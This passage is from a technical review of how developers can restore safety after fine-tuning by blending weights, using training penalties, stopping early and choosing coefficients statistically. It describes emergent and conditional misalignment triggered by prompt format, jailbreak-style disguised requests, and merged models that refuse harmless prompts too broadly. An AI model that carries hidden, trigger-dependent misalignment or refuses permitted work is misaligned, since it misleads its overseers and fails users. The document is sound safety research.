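All three rows appear to use the medical models. The figures are noisy. The first cell has 36%, while the main experiment gives 51% for what looks like the same mixture. But the three methods agree fairly well, and the narrow harm outlasts the broad misalignment in every cell. The most likely explanation is that shrinking the misaligned update caused most of the effect. If so, interpolation with the starting model should show the same pattern.

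However, it matters which entries are kept. Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries in the Qwen update preserved 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow harm. Some merging rules trim small changes from an update, so they may leave most of both effects in place.

Interpolating with the starting model would probably not reproduce one of Zhou and Rodolà's results. When they merged adapters at their natural lengths, giving the retrieval adapter a share of only 10% removed both harms completely. Scaling the misaligned update down to 90% could hardly do that alone, so the retrieval adapter must have contributed some realignment.

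Selective edits to the weights have done worse than shrinking the whole update. Nadaf subtracted the part of a misaligned update that lay along a "persona" direction, but that part was only 0.3% of the update by size, and removing it did not reduce the misalignment. Another edited model moved back towards misaligned answers when given a trigger prompt. Interpolation shrinks every part of the update, so it may not fail in the same way, but a blend that passes a test without triggers could still give misaligned answers when given one.

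All these experiments use LoRA adapters, and full fine-tuning may behave differently. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Full fine-tuning moved the model's internal state away from the misaligned persona. Blending a fully fine-tuned model with the original might therefore have little broad misalignment to remove, and testing for broad misalignment would not help find the narrow harm.

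### Defences during training

Developers can also try to prevent the spread while they train. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, first released in 2025, compare several ways of doing so. Two of them keep the model near its starting point, which makes them the closest relatives of interpolation. The KL penalty changes the training objective to

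L_task(θ) + λD_KL(θ, θ₀)

where D_KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the aligned starting model. The other, LDIFS, is the penalty on internal representations that Huang and colleagues tested on poisoned data.

Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that there is less pressure on the weights to produce it, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting does much the same with a system prompt that tells the model to be evil. The last two defences in the table mix in general instruction data equal to 5% of the task data. One selects this data at random, and the other selects examples that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does.

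The first two columns show the percentage of misaligned answers after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice. The others show percentage accuracy after separate training on two harmless tasks: algebra in which symbols such as + and × have swapped meanings, and answering questions in Faroese. The starting model scored zero on both tasks.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow medical harm | Swapped algebra | Faroese |
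|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 20.2 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Persona steering | 0.2 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 52.5 | 34.6 | 43.0 |
| Random general data | 4.4 | 52.0 | 28.5 | 40.9 |
| Selected general data | 1.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty left 8% of the broad misalignment and 69% of the narrow harm, so the broad misalignment faded more, as it did in the merges. The penalty also prevented the model from learning the swapped algebra, which requires answers to which the original model would assign very low probability. A blend might do poorly on such a task for a related reason, since it would need a large share of the fine-tuning update. But the penalty did not hurt performance on Faroese, so it does not always interfere with unfamiliar tasks. LDIFS, which also penalizes moving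 away from the original model, had practically no effect on either harm at any strength tested, so such a penalty does not guarantee safety by itself.

Selected general data gave the best balance by the researchers' own standard. They wanted customers to be able to teach a model relatively harmless narrow misbehaviour, so they counted keeping that behaviour as a success. The same result is alarming for a developer who trained on bad medical advice by accident, because broad misalignment falls to 1.5% but the medical answers do not improve.

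These are single runs, and the ranking changes in other settings. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, broad misalignment was 7.9% with selected data and 2.5% with the KL penalty. When the researchers trained a smaller model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence and to 88% with the KL penalty, but persona steering eliminated the gain. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that a little further training without the KL penalty lets the misalignment spread again. They did not test weight blending.

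### Stopping early

Stopping training earlier also keeps the weights closer to the original model's. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained twelve open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They looked for the last saved checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that checkpoint had at least 90% of the final task performance. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93% by step 8 of 40.

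The "task" in this experiment was writing insecure code, so stopping early gave a model that had learned nearly all of the narrow harm and almost none of the broad misalignment. That is a good result for a developer who wants insecure code, for example to test a security tool, but it is misleading for anyone else.

Broad misalignment was harder to avoid with bad medical advice. All twelve models became misaligned on the same benchmark, on average after only 38.6% of the task progress, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the task performance without broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein note that their benchmark's questions concern safety and harm, which overlap with reckless medical advice. The merging results show the same difficulty. At α = 0.9, the medical Qwen model kept about 86% of its narrow harm and 78% of its broad misalignment, so the two differed substantially only after the trained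 behaviour had weakened considerably.

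## Choosing the coefficient and measuring what was kept

A developer who has traced a trade-off curve still has to choose one value of α for the released model. That choice can matter as much as the decision to blend, and it is only as good as the measurements it is based on.

### Three ways to choose α

The simplest rule is to use α = 0.5 without searching for a better value. Wortsman and colleagues recommend this when a developer has no knowledge of the domain. It worked well for CLIP, but the value of α at which refusals disappear depends on the model and the update, and may not be above 0.5.

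Another common rule is to choose the α with the best task score on validation data. Farn and colleagues did this, trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The rule is convenient because developers usually have validation data already and don't need harmful requests to apply it. But it can pick an unsafe blend, as their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical conversations show. They applied the rule separately to three merging methods. The task score measures similarity to doctors' real answers, and the last two columns give attack success rates.

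| Model | Task score | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.524 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.571 | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Linear blend | 0.574 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| DARE | 0.576 | 5.6% | 23.4% |
| SLERP | 0.579 | 5.8% | 24.3% |

A developer who compared the three merges on task score alone would choose SLERP. Its lead over the linear blend is less than a tenth of the total task gain, but its attack success rate on HEx-PHI is six times as high. SLERP and linear interpolation follow almost the same path between two nearby models, so the most likely cause of these differences is that SLERP's best validation score came at a larger α.

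The rule did better on reasoning, where the chosen linear blend of the same model was more accurate than the fine-tuned model (69.2% against 67.8%) and had a lower HEx-PHI rate (6.4% against 12.4%). Presumably accuracy peaked at an α where most refusals were still intact. A developer cannot count on that, because the task score does not measure refusals. In the image experiments, the smaller CLIP model scored 82.6% on ImageNet at α = 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, while its average on the shifted sets fell from 61.4% to 59.8% over that range.

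A milder form of the problem can arise when a search sets each model's share in a merge of many models. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) merged eight expert models, one of them trained for safety, and chose the shares that gave the best average score over five fields, including safety. In such an average, a gain in mathematics can offset an equal loss in safety.

A safer rule is to set a limit on the attack success rate and take the largest α that stays within it. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) limits the loss of ability instead, because its fine-tuned model is more robust than the original. It uses the largest share of the fine-tuned model, up to 0.5, that keeps accuracy on a common-sense test within 0.05 of the original's. This share was 0.2 for one model, 0.3 for another and 0.5 for a third, so no single default would have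 suited all three.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests the starting model, the fine-tuned model and three blends. The figures in this table are invented. Wrongful refusals are refusals of harmless requests.

| α | Task accuracy | Attack success rate | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 81% | 36% | 5% |
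| 1 | 80% | 44% | 4% |

The default rule gives α = 0.5, choosing the best task score gives α = 0.75, and limiting attack success to 10% gives α = 0.25. The next table compares each choice with random routing between the two original models, set to reach the same task accuracy. Each cell lists accuracy, attack success and wrongful refusals.

| Rule | Blend | Random routing |
|---|---|---|
| Default, α = 0.5 | 76% / 16% / 7% | 76% / 36% / 4.4% |
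| Best task score, α = 0.75 | 81% / 36% / 5% | Cannot exceed 80% accuracy |
| Attack success at most 10%, α = 0.25 | 66% / 8% / 15% | 66% / 16% / 5.4% |

Beating random routing doesn't make a blend safe enough to release. The default blend answers fewer than half as many harmful requests as routing does, with a small rise in wrongful refusals. The blend with the best task score is more accurate than any routing scheme, yet it answers nine times as many harmful requests as the starting model. Its one-point lead over the fine-tuned model may also be due to chance, since each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points with 1,000 test questions.

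The blend within the safety limit answers half as many harmful requests as routing but refuses nearly three times as many harmless ones. If the developer had measured only the first two columns, the blend would have looked like a clear improvement. If the developer also limits wrongful refusals to 8%, only the starting model passes, and the next step would be to try values of α between those in the table.

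Real trade-offs can be less favourable. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested aligned models after merging skills into them. One of the updates they merged came from a version of Qwen2.5-7B whose refusals had been removed. Adding a single update at strength α is the same as interpolation. Attack success was 20% for the starting model, 26% at α = 0.2, 46% at α = 0.6 and about 61% at full strength. Routing would give about 28% and 44% at the two intermediate points, so blending was not clearly safer than routing.

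### How many blends and how many requests

Making a blend takes little work, but generating and judging thousands of answers for each one does not. Jeong and colleagues reduce this cost by measuring only the single experts and their equal-weight pairs, then fitting a quadratic curve to predict all other mixtures. With two models, this takes three measurements. If M₀, M_½ and M₁ are the scores at α = 0, 0.5 and 1, the prediction is

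M(α) ≈ (1 − α)(1 − 2α)M₀ + 4α(1 − α)M_½ + α(2α − 1)M₁

With eight experts, 36 measurements were enough to rank unseen mixtures by average score almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 on two model families. But on one of those families, the prediction for mathematics alone had a correlation of −0.24. This is a reason to model safety separately, since a prediction can be accurate for the average score and still be wrong for one of the abilities included in it.

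A smooth curve can also miss a sudden loss of refusals. In the earlier invented example, where requests flip at different values of α, the attack success rate is 0% at α = 0, 20% at 0.5 and 80% at 1. The curve fitted to these points, 80% × α², predicts 29% at α = 0.6, but the true rate is 50%. The developer can use the fit to decide which blends to try, but still has to measure the chosen one.

The measurement itself is uncertain. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, point out that choosing the setting with the best measured result gives no guarantee about its true risk. They recommend fixing a tolerated risk and keeping only settings for which even the worst plausible true risk is below it. *Learn then Test* (2021) set out this approach as a series of hypothesis tests. For a limit L, suppose a blend answers k of n harmful requests.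 The p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer if the true rate were exactly L:

p = P(Binomial(n, L) ≤ k)

Testing many settings normally requires a stricter threshold for each test. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) avoids this by testing settings in an order fixed in advance, starting with the safest and stopping at the first failed test. For blending, that means starting at α = 0 and increasing α until the p-value is above, say, 0.05.

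In the invented table, with L = 10% and 200 harmful requests, the starting model answers 8 requests and passes (p = 0.001). The blend at α = 0.25 answers 16 and fails (p = 0.21), even though its measured rate of 8% is under the limit. A blend can answer at most 12 of the 200 requests and still pass. With 1,000 requests, a blend with the same 8% rate would pass (p of about 0.02). A developer with a small test set therefore has to be more cautious about α.

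The guarantee covers only requests like those in the test, and a published list of harmful requests is not a random sample of what users will send. It also holds only if the developer followed the plan. A developer who instead tries several blends and reports the lowest rate will usually understate the risk. If five blends all have a true rate of 10% and the developer tests each on a separate set of 100 requests, the lowest of the five measured rates will average between 6% and 7%. Testing the chosen blend again on a fresh set of requests removes this bias.

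### When a model has lost ability

A model that produces nonsense can look safe to some judges because it gives no useful help with harmful requests. *Probing the Robustness* instructs its judge model to count awkward or nonsensical responses as safe if they pose no potential harm. Under that instruction, a blend that replied "C" to everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Llama Guard made the opposite error when it marked single-letter replies as unsafe.

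Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who reported that error, argue that researchers should tie safety measurements to a specific ability that fine-tuning was meant to teach. They trained four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using four adapter settings and saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They asked every checkpoint 1,840 harmful questions from four sources and measured accuracy on the four tasks with checkable answers. They also used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the responses, where a high value suggests incoherent text. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of responses that Llama Guard marked as harmful rose with perplexity, so part of the apparent loss of safety was a loss of ability.

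Their comparison of ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA shows how much the results depend on the rule for selecting a checkpoint. Each table cell gives task accuracy, then the percentage of harmful responses. For Safe LoRA, they picked one checkpoint for low harmfulness and another for high accuracy.

| Model and task | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
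| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B, mathematics | 76.8 / 7.0 | 71.0 / 5.1 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

In the first row, the checkpoint chosen purely for safety is 18 points less accurate than the more accurate checkpoint, and its rate of harmful responses is only 0.7 points lower. A paper that reported only harmfulness would make the worse choice look better. In the last row, Safe LoRA left the model less accurate and more harmful under both ways of choosing. The same comparison could be made for α, and a developer who minimised attack success without requiring a minimum task performance would end up near α = 0.

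The choice of questions and judge can also reverse a conclusion. After mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than its starting model on one list of harmful questions and less safe on another. SafeTune's benchmarks similarly gave conflicting results for a medical model. In one set of runs with the smallest Llama, harmful responses fell between the first and last epochs while compliance with harmful requests rose. The two measures differ because a model can respond to a harmful request safely without refusing, for example by explaining the risks.

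Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity along with safety. They also suggest rewriting harmful questions in the format of the fine-tuning task, so that a model trained on multiple-choice questions is also tested for safety with multiple-choice questions.

### Refusing too broadly

A blend can also write fluently but have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. Ma and colleagues report ability beside every safety figure because a merge that has lost ability may refuse everything.

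Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied a less extreme case in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, one on the CARES dataset to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. They then merged the two in equal shares by four methods. The experiment tests whether a high refusal rate implies sound judgement about harm, although it doesn't blend a fine-tuned model back with the starting model.

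| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept nearly all the refusals but almost none of the grading ability. Even the best graded only 12.9% of prompts correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four levels, which suggests that the models often gave no grade at all. Sending half the requests to each parent would have given 38.9% correct grades and 44.4% refusals, so merging strongly favoured refusal over grading. The merged models refused broadly, but they still answered 73% to 81% of harmless prompts.

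Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the updates. The two updates were almost perpendicular rather than opposed, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. But the refusal update was four to five times as large in every layer, partly because its dataset had about 29 times as many examples. TIES and DARE-TIES favour large changes, and when one update raised a weight and the other lowered it, the refusal model determined the direction 73.5% of the time.

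To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, the same number as the grading model. The results only partly support it. With DARE-TIES, grading rose to 20.0% and refusals fell to 29.2%, as the explanation predicts. With the other three methods, grading stayed at 10.5% or lower. The retrained model was also weaker at refusing on its own, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

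The linear merge may have failed for another reason. An equal average keeps half of each update, whatever their sizes, and half of the grading update might be too little to produce grades even without a competing skill. Blending the grading model with the starting model at α = 0.5 would test this, but the published comparison does not include that blend. If that blend also failed to produce grades, the result would apply directly to interpolation. A blend could keep its refusals but lose finer judgement, and an attack success rate would not measure that loss.

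### Plain and disguised requests

A model may refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly but answer it when it is disguised. Ma and colleagues compared responses to plain and disguised requests in aligned models with added skills, using six starting models from five families. They counted an answer as harmful only if two separate judges agreed that it was.

Safety on plain harmful requests did not predict safety on disguised ones. Among several merged models that were about equally safe on plain requests, those based on Qwen and Gemma answered 60% to 76% of disguised requests, while those based on Llama and Phi-4 answered far fewer. The Gemma merge was the safest on plain requests, answering 2%, yet it answered 60% of the disguised ones.

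The starting Gemma model already answered 64% of the disguised requests, so merging had not caused the weakness and interpolation could not be expected to repair it. A developer therefore needs to test the starting model under attack too, to know whether it has any resistance that interpolation could recover.

Ma and colleagues also found that adding a mathematics skill seemed to make two of the models safer on plain requests. When they read the answers, they found that most of the improvement came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Farn and colleagues found that merging did not improve some categories of harm at all, so the overall harm rate can fall while a dangerous category stays the same.

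### Prompts that resemble the training data

General safety tests can miss misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment, but when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

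The effect was larger with code. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when the model was told in the system prompt to answer as a Python string. Further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation did not remove the problem either.

Dubiński and colleagues tested changes to the training data and prompts rather than weight blending, so a blend might behave differently. But the merges that Zhou and Rodolà tested also lost their broad misalignment before they lost the narrow harmful behavior they had learned. Both findings are reasons to test a blend on the subject and in the format of its training data.

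### An evaluation procedure

A developer can guard against most of these errors with a procedure like this one:

1. Set the limits before making any blends: a maximum attack success rate, a maximum rate of wrongful refusals and a minimum task score.
2. Divide each set of test questions in two. Use one part to choose α and keep the other unseen.
3. Test the starting and fine-tuned models first, on plain and disguised requests. They fix the routing line and show how much safety there is to recover.
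4. Measure task performance, attack success and wrongful refusals for a range of α. Check perplexity, use two judges and read a sample of the responses, especially where the judges disagree.
5. Work upwards from α = 0 and stop when a blend no longer meets the safety limits with a margin for sampling error. Among the blends that pass, take the one with the best task score, or the lower α if the scores are too close to separate. Compare it with random routing at the same task score.
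6. Test that one blend on the unseen questions. If it fails, choose again and use another fresh set for the next final test.
7. Include in the final test disguised requests, harmful and harmless questions from the trained domain, and prompts in the format of the training data. If the model must judge degrees of risk, test that separately from refusal. Report each category of harm as well as the average.
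8. Repeat the fine-tuning with a different random seed and check that the same α still passes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so an α chosen for one run may be unsafe for the next.
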